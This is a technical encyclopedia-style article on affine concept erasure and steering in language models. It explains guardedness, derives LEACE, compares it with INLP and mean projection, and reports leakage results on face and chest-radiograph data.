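# Affine steering, concept erasure and linear relational concepts in language models

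## Representations, concepts and affine maps

Affine concept erasure, affine steering and linear relational concepts are methods for reading and changing the vectors that a language model computes while it processes text. They rely on the observation that a property people can name, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, often appears in those vectors so simply that one matrix and one fixed shift can remove it or swap one of its values for another. Researchers developed most of the methods between 2022 and 2024, on models such as BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2, and have used them to reduce gender bias in classifiers, make generated text less toxic, and measure how far a model relies on a given piece of information.

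### From a sentence to vectors

Take the text "The keys to the cabinet", which a competent language model continues with "are" and not with "is". The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; suppose that here each of the five words is one token. A transformer, the architecture that most language models share, then looks up a vector for each token in a table and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it, each layer adds something to the vector it receives. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update for token i at layer l as

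h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here a is the output of the attention block, a weighted mix of information from token i and the tokens before it, and f is the output of the feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. After some layers, the vector at "cabinet" can therefore encode that the subject was plural. After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

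A representation is the vector that the model computes for a word or text at a given layer. In a 32-layer model, the five tokens above have 160 representations, not counting the vectors looked up before the first layer. Researchers often represent a whole text by its last token's vector, because in GPT-like models only that vector is computed from the entire text.

Retraining changes the weights, the numbers stored in the model's matrices, and so affects every later input, whereas overwriting a representation leaves the weights unchanged. To overwrite one, the experimenter attaches a small function, called a forward hook, to a chosen layer. The function takes the current vector at "cabinet" and returns a different one, which the next layer then uses. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses such hooks on frozen models to zero activations, scale them, add noise to them or replace them.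 Removing the hook restores the original model. An edit can also depend on the computation so far. *OrigaMI* (2026), which describes a system for running such experiments at scale, gives the example of testing a vector at one layer and adding a "refusal" vector at a later layer only if the test succeeds.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) narrows the contrast between steering and retraining by deriving an equivalence between updating weights and shifting activations when the changes are small. It reports steering accuracy within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of full retraining, with 0.04 per cent of the parameters trained. The equivalence may break down when the changes are large.

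### Four words in two dimensions

The example below uses invented representations with two components. Real ones have hundreds or thousands, but two are enough to show every operation. A concept is a labelled property of a word or text. Here the concept is grammatical number, with label 1 for plural and 0 for singular.

| Word | Label | Representation | After orthogonal projection | After oblique projection | After shifting the singulars |
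|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 1 | (4, 0) | (0.8, −1.6) | (2, −1) | (4, 0) |
| key | 0 | (0, −2) | (0.8, −1.6) | (2, −1) | (4, 0) |
| cats | 1 | (0, 2) | (−0.8, 1.6) | (−2, 1) | (0, 2) |
| cat | 0 | (−4, 0) | (−0.8, 1.6) | (−2, 1) | (0, 2) |

A class mean is the average representation of the words that share a label. The plural mean is (2, 1) and the singular mean is (−2, −1), so the difference between them is (4, 2).

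The covariance of two components is the average product of their deviations from their own means. A covariance matrix contains the covariance of every pair of components, with the variances on its diagonal. Here the first component has variance 8, the second has variance 2, and their covariance is 0.

Cross-covariance is the same calculation applied to a component and a label. For the first component, the average of value times label is (4 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1, and there is nothing to subtract because the component's mean is zero. The second component gives 0.5. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows that these numbers always equal the class's share of the examples times the gap between the class mean and the overall mean, which here is ½ × (2, 1). The cross-covariance is therefore zero exactly when the class means are equal. This is also the condition for linear guardedness,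 under which no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess.

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a concept from representations. A linear probe multiplies each component by a weight and sums the results, sometimes adding a constant. With weights (1, 2) and no constant, both plurals score 4 and both singulars score −4, so the probe separates them perfectly.

Those weights point along (1, 2), about 37 degrees from the difference of means, which points along (2, 1). In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) stress that a probe and a steering vector respond differently to a change of coordinates, even though both have the same number of components. For example, halving the first component of every point changes the mean difference from (4, 2) to (2, 2). The probe's first weight must double to keep its scores the same, so its weights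 change from (1, 2) to (2, 2). They now point the same way although the words have not changed, so the angle between them depends partly on the choice of coordinates.

Halving the first component had the same effect as whitening, up to scale. Whitening is a linear map that gives the data the same variance in every direction and removes covariance between components. Belrose and colleagues write it as the pseudo-inverse of the square root of the covariance matrix (a pseudo-inverse is a generalized inverse that exists even when the data do not vary in some directions). For the four words, whitening divides the first component by √8 and the second by √2, which moves the points to the corners of a square.

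A projection is a linear map that has no further effect when applied again. Both projections in the table move every point along the direction (2, 1) until it reaches a line. In the orthogonal projection, the line is perpendicular to that direction, and the matrix has rows (0.2, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.8). In the oblique projection, the line passes through (2, −1), and the matrix has rows (0.5, −1) and (−0.25, 0.5). Both projections send "keys" and "key" to one point and "cats" and "cat" to another, which removes number but keeps the identity of the word. The oblique projection is equivalent to whitening the points, projecting them orthogonally, and mapping them back to the original coordinates. It moves the points less, with a mean squared distance of 5 compared with 6.8 for the orthogonal projection.

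An affine map multiplies a vector x by a matrix A and adds a fixed vector b, giving Ax + b. The projections above need no b because the overall mean is zero. In the last column of the table, A leaves the vector unchanged and b is (4, 2), which is added only to the singulars. If A has an inverse, the map keeps straight lines straight and preserves the dimension of subspaces, but it can change angles and lengths. The matrix of a projection like the two above has no inverse because it flattens the whole plane onto a line. Kernels and relation maps extend these ideas. A kernel is a similarity function used in place of an inner product in a larger space. A relation map takes the representation of a subject such as "France" to that of an object such as "Paris".

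### The linear representation hypothesis

In the toy data, the step from singular to plural is the same for both nouns by design. According to the linear representation hypothesis, real networks also represent features of the input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the current popularity of the phrase to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. They count two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, a great many of which assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method.

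Evidence for linear representations goes back to 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found that in word vectors "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". The result depended on the test. GloVe, a later set of word vectors, reached 75 per cent on one collection of analogies but less than 30 per cent on a larger one. Stronger evidence came in 2023, when Nanda and colleagues examined a small GPT model trained only on move sequences of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white discs reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99 per cent. A linear probe may therefore fail because the experimenter has labelled the wrong concept. Intervention provided another kind of support. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they amplified it, the model began writing about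 the bridge.

There are also general reasons to expect linearity. Networks consist largely of affine maps, which handle directions easily. Layers also have enough capacity, since *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can hold exponentially many linearly readable features relative to its number of neurons.

The best-known exceptions are the days of the week and the months. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that no rotation and shift can split into parts that are independent or never occur together. They found the days and the months arranged in order around circles. To test whether models use these circles, they posed problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems; Llama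 3 8B solved 29 and 143. In early layers, changing the position on the circle to that of another day and replacing the rest of the vector with its average had almost as large an effect as swapping in the whole vector from a prompt about that day. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 weekday problems, so finding a circle in a model does not prove that the model computes with it.

Circular features, such as the days of the week, are less of a problem for affine methods than the word "non-linear" suggests. A circle lies in a plane, which is a two-dimensional linear subspace, and Engels and colleagues themselves call such features linear in that sense. A projection that removes the plane removes the weekday. On an idealised circle, a rotation by a seventh of a turn is an affine map that advances every day by one. No single steering vector can do that, because the step from Monday to Tuesday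 points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday.

Engels and colleagues found that the representation of "very early on Monday" shifted towards Sunday, and took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this interpretation in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times did shift the weekday representation, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much. When they moved a layer-2 representation around the ring in equal steps, the model's output stayed nearly constant close to each day and changed quickly in between. At layer 28, close to the output, the response was smoother. Steering a representation half the distance to a target therefore may not change the concept by half.

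Lee and colleagues also list other shapes, such as concentric layers for token position in a recurrent network and spirals for numbers in two-digit addition. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a linear direction, "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The weak version, that some features are linear directions, is compatible with every counterexample and so is not very informative. Lee and colleagues propose stating the claim for one model, layer, feature and dataset at a time, which seems right and makes the claim falsifiable. They also point out an unresolved gap between theory and experiment. The theorems that predict linear structure concern the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network.

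### Removing, exchanging and finding

This algebra has three uses. Concept erasure changes representations so that a specified class of classifiers can no longer predict the concept. Steering changes them while the model is running so that they carry a chosen value of the concept. Identification only finds where the model encodes the concept, for instance by training a probe at every layer. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) treats identification as the first stage of any attempt at control, and the same vector often serves for both identification and control. Yao and colleagues cite work on refusal by Arditi and colleagues, who estimated one difference of means, added it to activations in one experiment and projected it out in another.

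A successful probe shows that a vector contains information about a concept, but not that later layers use that information. Testing whether they do requires an intervention.

Removal and exchange are easier to confuse, because both make the class means equal. Suppose a later layer selects "is" or "are" using the probe score from the toy example, with weights (1, 2). The oblique projection gives every word a score of 0, which favors neither verb, while the shift gives every word a score of 4, which always leads to "are".

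Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Representation Surgery* that a model does not necessarily write less toxic text when its representations no longer separate toxic from non-toxic text. It has lost a distinction that it could have used to avoid toxic text, and it might even produce more of it. They raise this as a possibility and do not measure it, but their argument does not depend on a measurement, because erasure makes the two classes look alike without determining what the model will write. Getting non-toxic text requires moving the toxic representations to where the non-toxic ones are. Erasure does suit a classifier that predicts professions from biographies, where the goal is to remove the gender distinction.

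The affine erasure map is the same for every input, so it needs no labels once fitted. The steering maps that Singh and colleagues define, however, act only on the class to be changed, so the representations in that class must first be identified. For example, adding (4, 2) to "keys", which is already plural, moves it to (8, 2), where none of the four words was. Labels are not available during text generation, so Singh and colleagues apply the map whenever the current representation is closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one.

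## When a concept cannot be read by a linear classifier

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2023) tests concept erasure by measuring how much the representation helps the best classifier in a fixed family. The test is restricted to one family because an affine edit cannot in general remove all information about a concept without destroying much else. The measure is the cross-entropy loss of the best classifier that ignores the representation, minus the loss of the best one that uses it. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label, averaged over examples. If the difference is below a small number ε, the concept counts as guarded up to ε. With two equally common labels, a classifier that ignores the representation can do no better than give each label probability ½, for a loss of log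 2, or about 0.693.

Belrose and colleagues extended this definition in *LEACE* to other losses. Let X be the representation, Z the label and V a family of predictors that includes every constant. X guards Z if, for every loss L under consideration, the lowest expected loss within V,

inf over η in V of E[L(η(X), Z)],

is as high as any random vector in place of X could make it. A vector that always equals zero is one such worst case, because every predictor is constant on it. The definition therefore comes down to a comparison: X guards Z exactly when no predictor in V has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction.

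In linear guardedness, V contains the affine predictors η(x) = b + Wx, and the losses are all those convex in the prediction. Under a convex loss, the loss of an average of predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy and squared error are convex, but the error rate, which counts each prediction as right or wrong, is not.

### Four equivalent conditions

If every class has positive probability, the following conditions are equivalent:

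- For every convex loss, the best constant prediction is optimal among affine predictors.
- Every class has the same mean, so E[X | Z = j] = E[X] for each class j.
- The cross-covariance of X and Z is zero.
- Every affine predictor has the same average output in every class, which Belrose and colleagues call statistical parity.

To see why equal means are enough, take any affine predictor and group the examples by label. Within a group the label is fixed, so by Jensen's inequality, replacing all the predictions in the group by their average cannot raise the expected loss. Because the predictor is affine, that average is simply its prediction at the group's mean. All the groups have the same mean, so all of them end up with the same prediction:

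E[L(b + WX, Z)] ≥ E[L(b + W·E[X | Z], Z)] = E[L(b + W·E[X], Z)]

The right-hand side is the loss of a constant predictor. Whatever weights the probe uses, some constant does at least as well.

The converse needs only one loss. Take two classes, let p be the probability that Z = 1, and suppose that the best constant prediction is optimal for cross-entropy. That prediction gives label 1 the probability p. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score is the predicted probability minus the label, so the gradient with respect to the weights is

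E[(p − Z)X] = p(E[X] − E[X | Z = 1])

The left-hand side must be zero at an optimum, so the mean of class 1, and therefore the mean of class 0, must equal the overall mean. The left-hand side is also minus the cross-covariance. A logistic probe can therefore reduce its loss by moving its weights away from zero along the cross-covariance, unless the cross-covariance is zero, in which case no direction helps. Belrose and colleagues prove the same for any number of classes. So if an optimally trained logistic probe cannot beat a constant, no affine predictor can beat one under any other convex loss either.

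The four words of the toy example pass this test after the oblique projection, since the plural and singular means are then both (0, 0). A logistic probe with weights (1, 2) had a loss of about 0.018 before the projection, but no logistic probe can get below 0.693 after it. The toy example is unusually easy, though, because the projection put "keys" and "key" on exactly the same point. No classifier of any kind could tell them apart, which is much more than linear guardedness requires.

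In writing on fairness, statistical parity usually means equal rates of decisions, such as the same share of each group getting a loan. The appendix of *LEACE* uses the term in a weaker sense, requiring only that the predictor's real-valued output have the same average in each group. Groups with equal average scores can still have very different shares of members above a cut-off.

The proof relies on an affine predictor, a convex loss and averages over all data points with a given label. Each of the next three examples drops one of these.

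### A product of two components

Suppose X is equally likely to be (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and its label is the sign of x₁x₂. The two positive points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), average to (0, 0), as do the two negative points. Because the class means are equal, X linearly guards the label, but a nonlinear classifier can still recover it exactly by multiplying the two components.

Adding the product of the two components as a third would make the classes linearly separable, and kernel classifiers add such components implicitly. Ravfogel and colleagues use the same arrangement, with a cluster in each quadrant, to show how a softmax classifier with several outputs can recover a guarded concept.

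Real representations contain a good deal of such non-linear information. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* using CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of faces annotated with attributes such as smiling or wearing earrings. They took representations from four image models, erased one attribute at a time with LEACE, the affine eraser that changes the data least, and then trained attackers to predict it. They scored the attackers by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. On photographs of people who were not in the data used to fit the eraser or train the attackers, linear attackers averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the image model, and small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903. The mathematics does not depend on the representations coming from image models.

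### A threshold that is right 95 per cent of the time

Suppose the representation X is a single number. For class 0, X is 0. For class 1, X is 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1, so its mean is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Both classes have the same mean, so X linearly guards the label. But a classifier that predicts class 1 whenever X is above 0.5 gets all of class 0 and 90 per cent of class 1 right, for 95 per cent accuracy on balanced classes.

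There is no contradiction, because the error rate is not a convex loss. A logistic probe with the same threshold and score x − 0.5 has a loss of 0.474 on each of the 95 per cent of examples that it classifies correctly, and about 9.5 on each of the remaining 5 per cent, which lie at x = −9. The average is 0.925, worse than the 0.693 from always predicting a probability of one half. Every other nonzero slope also does worse than that constant prediction, so logistic regression trained to its optimum sets the slope to zero and fails to detect the concept.

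Singh and colleagues describe guardedness as meaning that no linear classifier can recover the concept above chance. That is false for accuracy, although their formal definition is unaffected because it uses a convex loss. It is also false for ranking, since scoring the examples by x itself gives an AUROC of 0.9. He and colleagues note more generally that some linear scores can still be informative under AUROC when the means are equal. They add that an optimally fitted logistic probe will nonetheless have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on its fitting data, because its output there is constant.

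Because loss and accuracy can give different results, Ravfogel and colleagues added a second definition, which requires the best classifier in the family to gain less than ε in accuracy from using the representation. For two balanced groups, they prove that the decisions of any binary linear classifier are then nearly independent of the group. The differences between the groups' decision rates, added over the two possible decisions, come to at most 4ε. The example reaches this limit with an accuracy gain of 0.45. The threshold assigns 90 per cent of one class and none of the other to "class 1", and 10 and 100 per cent to "class 0", so the differences add up to 1.8, which is 4 × 0.45. Anyone who cares about decisions should therefore check accuracy directly, at more than one threshold. However, the example depends on a small, distant subgroup that cancels the rest of its class, and how often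 erased representations look like that is an empirical question.

### A concept that reappears within each task label

The third example adds a second label. The representation should reveal Y, such as a diagnosis, and hide Z. Half of the examples have Z = 1, and Y = 1 for 75 per cent of these and for 25 per cent of those with Z = 0. Let X = Y − 0.5Z.

| Y | Z | Share of examples | X |
|---|---|---|---|
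| 1 | 1 | 37.5% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 12.5% | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 12.5% | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 37.5% | 0 |

The mean of X is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 when Z = 1 and 0.25 when Z = 0, so X linearly guards Z. Among the examples with Y = 1, however, the mean of X is 0.5 when Z = 1 and 1 when Z = 0. Among those with Y = 0, it is −0.5 when Z = 1 and 0 when Z = 0. Someone who knows both X and Y can therefore compute Z exactly with the linear formula 2(Y − X), whereas guessing Z from Y alone is correct only 75 per cent of the time.

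He and colleagues study this situation for hospitals that share representations of medical images instead of the images themselves. They separate what an outsider can infer about Z from Y alone, which they call imputation, from what the representation adds once Y is known, which they call conditional leakage. No edit to the representation can prevent imputation by someone who has Y. Its extent depends on

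β = P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 0)

and the best AUROC that Y alone can give is ½ + |β|/2. In the table β is 0.5, so this ceiling is 0.75.

Their main theorem is that if β is not zero, a representation cannot satisfy linear guardedness both overall and within each value of Y while keeping a linear signal about Y. Suppose an affine score averages g₁ when Y = 1 and g₀ when Y = 0, regardless of Z. Its averages over the examples with Z = 1 and Z = 0 then differ by β(g₁ − g₀). Overall guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so g₁ = g₀ and the score no longer separates the values of Y on average. If the representation is guarded overall, an affine score that still separates them must therefore depend on Z among examples with the same Y. If the gap between the two values of Y is d in both groups, the scores of the group with Z = 1 must shift by −βd relative to the other group. In the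 table, d is 1 and the shift is −0.5, which is the term −0.5Z.

That shift also damages the task. It leaves the two most common kinds of example, in the first and last rows of the table, 0.5 apart instead of 1. Stronger erasure does not avoid this conflict. He et al. show that if β is not zero, any representation that is statistically independent of Z but still contains information about Y must leak Z within some value of Y. Leakage can also occur when β is zero. For example, if Y and Z are independent fair coin tosses and the representation records only whether they match, the representation alone gives no information about Z, but together with Y it determines Z.

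He and colleagues tested the theory on 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had invasive treatment. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed pneumothorax, which makes β about 0.77 and the imputation ceiling 0.886. The table gives AUROCs on new patients for representations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs. He and colleagues propose TC-LEACE as the remedy.

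| Prediction | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, logistic attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

An auditor who looked only at the first row would probably approve the LEACE release, because 0.804 is below the figure an attacker could reach from the diagnosis alone. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, an attacker could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. Most of that figure has little to do with the theorem, which concerns only linear scores. This attacker could use a neural network, so it also exploits non-linear information of the kind shown in the product example. The logistic attacker,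 which is limited to linear scores, reached only 0.606. On the task itself, LEACE reduced the linear probe's AUROC by 0.176, and 73 per cent of this loss came from comparing patients who differed in tube status, where the theory predicts it. The neural network lost only 0.021.

TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE) equalises the means of the tube and no-tube groups separately among patients with and without pneumothorax. It lets the overall means differ by as much as the association between tube and diagnosis implies. For two binary labels, it removes at most two directions, where LEACE removes one. Fitting it requires both labels, but the result is a single affine map that can be applied without them. TC-LEACE cut the linear probe's loss from 0.176 to 0.042, while leakage within a diagnosis stayed about the same as under LEACE. The representation is therefore more useful, but it hides the tube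 label little or no better, and He and colleagues state that neither eraser stops non-linear attackers. SPLINCE, which preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label, still faces the conflict because it enforces equal means overall.

Another method, which fits a regression of the representation on the attribute and subtracts the result, raised a neural-network attacker's AUROC within a diagnosis from 0.877 to 0.944. The toy example shows how this can happen. If the original representation is X = Y, it discloses nothing about Z beyond what Y does. The two groups' means differ by 0.5, so the method subtracts 0.5Z. This produces the representation in the first table, from which anyone who knows Y can read Z.

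How much this matters depends on how strongly the two labels are associated. Across 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, most of them weakly associated, TC-LEACE's advantage for the linear task probe was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The advantage appeared mainly in the most strongly associated third of pairs. The radiograph result comes from one pair of labels, and each test set contained only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also supports the general point. It fits a separate linear probe for the concept within each task class and finds that low linear leakage overall does not generally imply low leakage once the task is held fixed.

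### Population and sample

All the conditions above concern expectations over a population, but an eraser can equalise only the means of the sample used to fit it. The guarantee is exact on that sample. In every test He and colleagues ran with LEACE, a linear probe trained and scored on the fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. This result follows from the algebra, so it is not evidence about new data, although an auditor might easily present it as such.

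Ravfogel and colleagues define an empirical version of guardedness for finite datasets but leave its error bounds to future work. In their experiment, they trained an eraser against a linear adversary and used it to erase gender from BERT representations of short biographies. A binary classifier built to leak gender still recovered some of it on held-out data.

He and colleagues estimate the size of such a remainder. Suppose the representation has d components, whitened so that the variance within each class is about 1 in every direction, and the sample has n examples, a share p of them positive. Each component of the estimated mean difference then has an error variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)). The eraser removes the estimated direction, which leaves the errors in the other d − 1 directions. The squared distance between the true class means after erasure is therefore about

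(d − 1)/(np(1 − p))

If the concept was strong to begin with, exactly how strong does not matter. With 768 components and 20,000 balanced examples, the squared distance is about 0.15. For Gaussian classes, an attacker who knew the leftover direction could reach an AUROC of about 0.61. With 200,000 examples, the AUROC falls to about 0.53. Real attackers have to estimate the direction from their own data and do less well.

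Sampling error is worst in small groups. Among patients without pneumothorax, TC-LEACE had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 images with a tube, and a logistic attacker reached 0.651. When He and colleagues instead fitted the eraser on the representations to be released, the attacker dropped to 0.502, so nearly all of that leakage came from sampling error. The same change lowered the attacker's score against LEACE only from 0.608 to 0.564. The theorem predicts this remaining leakage, because LEACE does not equalise the means within a diagnosis even when the estimates are perfect.

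Sampling error can also be mistaken for a property of the concept. A binary concept has a cross-covariance of rank one, so in the population, removing a single direction is enough to erase it. Iterative nullspace projection, an older method, trains a probe, projects out its direction and repeats until new probes fail. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) argues that needing many rounds does not show that the model spreads the concept over many dimensions. A change of coordinates can turn one round into two without changing the number of directions that need removing, and some of what later probes find is only sampling error.

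## Erasing a concept with the smallest affine change

Researchers had been projecting concepts out of representations for years before Belrose and colleagues showed, in 2023, that a linear eraser only has to make the class means equal. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated a gender direction from the differences between the vectors of paired words such as "she" and "he", and removed it from words that should be neutral, such as the names of professions. They found the direction with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. But the direction of greatest variation need not be the one that separates the class means, and if the two differ, a probe can still predict gender from what is left.

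Ravfogel and four co-authors published iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in 2020. INLP repeatedly trains a probe to predict the concept and deletes the probe's direction. Each new probe checks whether the concept can still be predicted, a check the 2016 method lacked, but every round removes more of the representation, and the process may not finish. Belrose and colleagues used INLP to remove part-of-speech information (18 tags, such as noun and verb) from BERT. Twenty rounds deleted 360 of the model's 768 dimensions, and a probe still did better than always guessing the most common tag.

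*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar failure with a different concept, whether a language model's answer is correct. After 32 rounds of INLP, probes on five models still had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.75. Deleting one direction found by R-LACE, a method that treats erasure as a game against an adversary, lowered the AUROC to about 0.5 in every model, which shows that INLP had been deleting the wrong directions.

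A two-dimensional example shows how that can happen. Suppose the components x₁ and x₂ each have mean 0 and variance 2, and their covariance is 1. Two equally common classes have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so only x₁ differs between them on average. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the best linear probe still has weights proportional to (2, −1), and it is right 92 per cent of the time. It gives x₂ a negative weight because x₁ and x₂ share some variation unrelated to the class, and subtracting x₂ cancels part of it.

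Deleting the direction (2, −1) moves the class means to (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4). The means still differ, and a new probe is right 61 per cent of the time. All the points now lie on a single line, so the second round of INLP deletes that line and puts every point at (0, 0), which removes all other information along with the concept.

Two later methods choose a better direction. Mean projection (Haghighatkhah et al., 2022) deletes the direction of the difference between the class means. Spectral attribute removal, or SAL (Shao et al., 2023), deletes the leading left singular vectors of the cross-covariance matrix, which are the directions that covary most strongly with the labels. With two classes the methods are equivalent, and in the example both send (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂) in one step. Both guarantee linear guardedness, provided that the number of directions SAL deletes is at least the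 rank of the cross-covariance matrix, though their inventors had not proved this. Nobody had yet shown whether another map could give the same guarantee while changing the data less.

### Deriving LEACE

Let the eraser be an affine map r(x) = Px + b, and write Σ_XZ for the cross-covariance of the representation X and the label Z. Adding a constant leaves covariances unchanged, and multiplying by P multiplies them by P, so

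Cov(PX + b, Z) = PΣ_XZ

A concept is linearly guarded exactly when its labels have zero cross-covariance with the representation, so the map guards the concept exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0. With two classes, every column of Σ_XZ is a multiple of the difference between the class means, so P must send that difference to zero.

Shrinking a direction is not enough to erase a concept. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) examines a filter that shrinks the directions in which a set of activations varies without removing any direction entirely. The filter's matrix is invertible, so a new probe can include the inverse in its weights and reproduce any score a probe could compute from the unfiltered activations. Averaged over three language models and seven targets, newly trained probes had a balanced accuracy of 0.893 and an AUROC of 0.928 both with and without the filter.

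Many matrices P satisfy PΣ_XZ = 0, including the zero matrix. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the map that satisfies this constraint with the smallest mean squared change, E‖r(X) − X‖². Shifting the overall mean adds the squared length of the shift to the mean squared change and doesn't affect the constraint, so the best b keeps the mean fixed, which gives b = E[X] − P·E[X]. From here on, we can take the mean to be zero.

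We can find P one output component at a time. Component i of PX is a weighted sum of the components of X. It must have zero covariance with the label, and it should be as close as possible to Xᵢ. This is a regression problem, and whitening makes it easy to solve.

Let W be the whitening matrix, so that the components of U = WX are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Rotate them so that the first few, say ℓ of them, account for all the covariance with the label. The original component is then a sum

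Xᵢ = c₁U₁ + c₂U₂ + …

and its replacement is another sum a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + …, with coefficients still to be chosen. Because the U's are uncorrelated with unit variance, the mean squared difference between the two sums is (c₁ − a₁)² + (c₂ − a₂)² + …. The constraint forces the first ℓ coefficients of the replacement to be zero. It puts no restriction on the others, so the cheapest choice is to leave them as they were. Putting the components back together gives the formula

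r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − E[X])

where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ. Read from the right, the formula whitens the centred vector, keeps only the part that covaries with the label, and maps that part back to the original coordinates. Subtracting it from x completes the erasure.

Because each component was a separate problem, weighting some components more heavily in the distance would not change any of the solutions. Belrose and colleagues show that the same map is optimal for every distance that comes from an inner product, so we don't have to decide which distance suits a language model.

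### Why the projection is oblique

The constraint fixes the direction that P deletes but not the line on which the points land. An orthogonal projection takes each point to the nearest point on a given line or plane, but the best line need not be perpendicular to the deleted direction.

With two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula becomes quite simple. Let δ be the difference between the class means, and let v = Σ⁻¹δ, which points along the weights of a least-squares linear probe. Then, for centred x,

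r(x) = x − δ(v·x)/(v·δ)

LEACE measures the concept with the probe's weights and subtracts along the difference between the means. INLP uses the probe's weights for both steps, and mean projection uses the difference between the means for both, so these two methods are orthogonal projections. All three methods coincide only if v and δ point the same way.

In the example, δ is (2, 0) and v points along (2, −1). The formula gives

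r(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂) − (x₁ − x₂/2, 0) = (x₂/2, x₂)

Its mean squared change is E(x₁ − x₂/2)² = 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Mean projection replaces x₁ with 0, so its mean squared change is E(x₁²) = 2.

| Method | Result for (x₁, x₂) | Mean of the first class afterwards | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂, 0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂) | (0.2, 0.4) | 1.2 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 4 |
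| Mean projection | (0, x₂) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | (0, 0) | 1.5 |

LEACE makes a smaller change than mean projection because the two components are correlated. Both classes have an average x₂ of 0, so copying a multiple of x₂ into the first position doesn't help a linear probe predict the class. The best linear estimate of x₁ from x₂ is x₂/2. LEACE replaces x₁ with this estimate, while mean projection replaces it with zero. Without the correlation, the estimate would be zero and the two maps would be the same.

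An oblique projection can lengthen individual vectors, as it does here when (0, 2) becomes (1, 2). In early trials of erasure at every layer, Belrose and colleagues saw the vectors at some layers grow until the calculation broke down. They now mix the LEACE matrix with SAL's orthogonal one if the total variance after erasure would exceed the original variance. The mixture still erases the concept because both matrices send Σ_XZ to zero, and so does their average. In exact arithmetic, the total variance should never increase, because each new component is a least-squares estimate of the old one and cannot have a larger variance. Numerical error in the fit must therefore trigger the correction.

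### Which classes the eraser covers

With k classes, the cross-covariance has rank at most k − 1, so LEACE deletes at most k − 1 dimensions. For the 18 parts of speech in BERT it deletes 17, where INLP had deleted 360 without finishing. The difference matters in amnesic probing, in which researchers remove information from a model and measure how much worse it performs, because a drop in performance is hard to interpret if the edit also removed other things. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, start from the finding that INLP introduces random modifications and turn to mean projection and LEACE instead.

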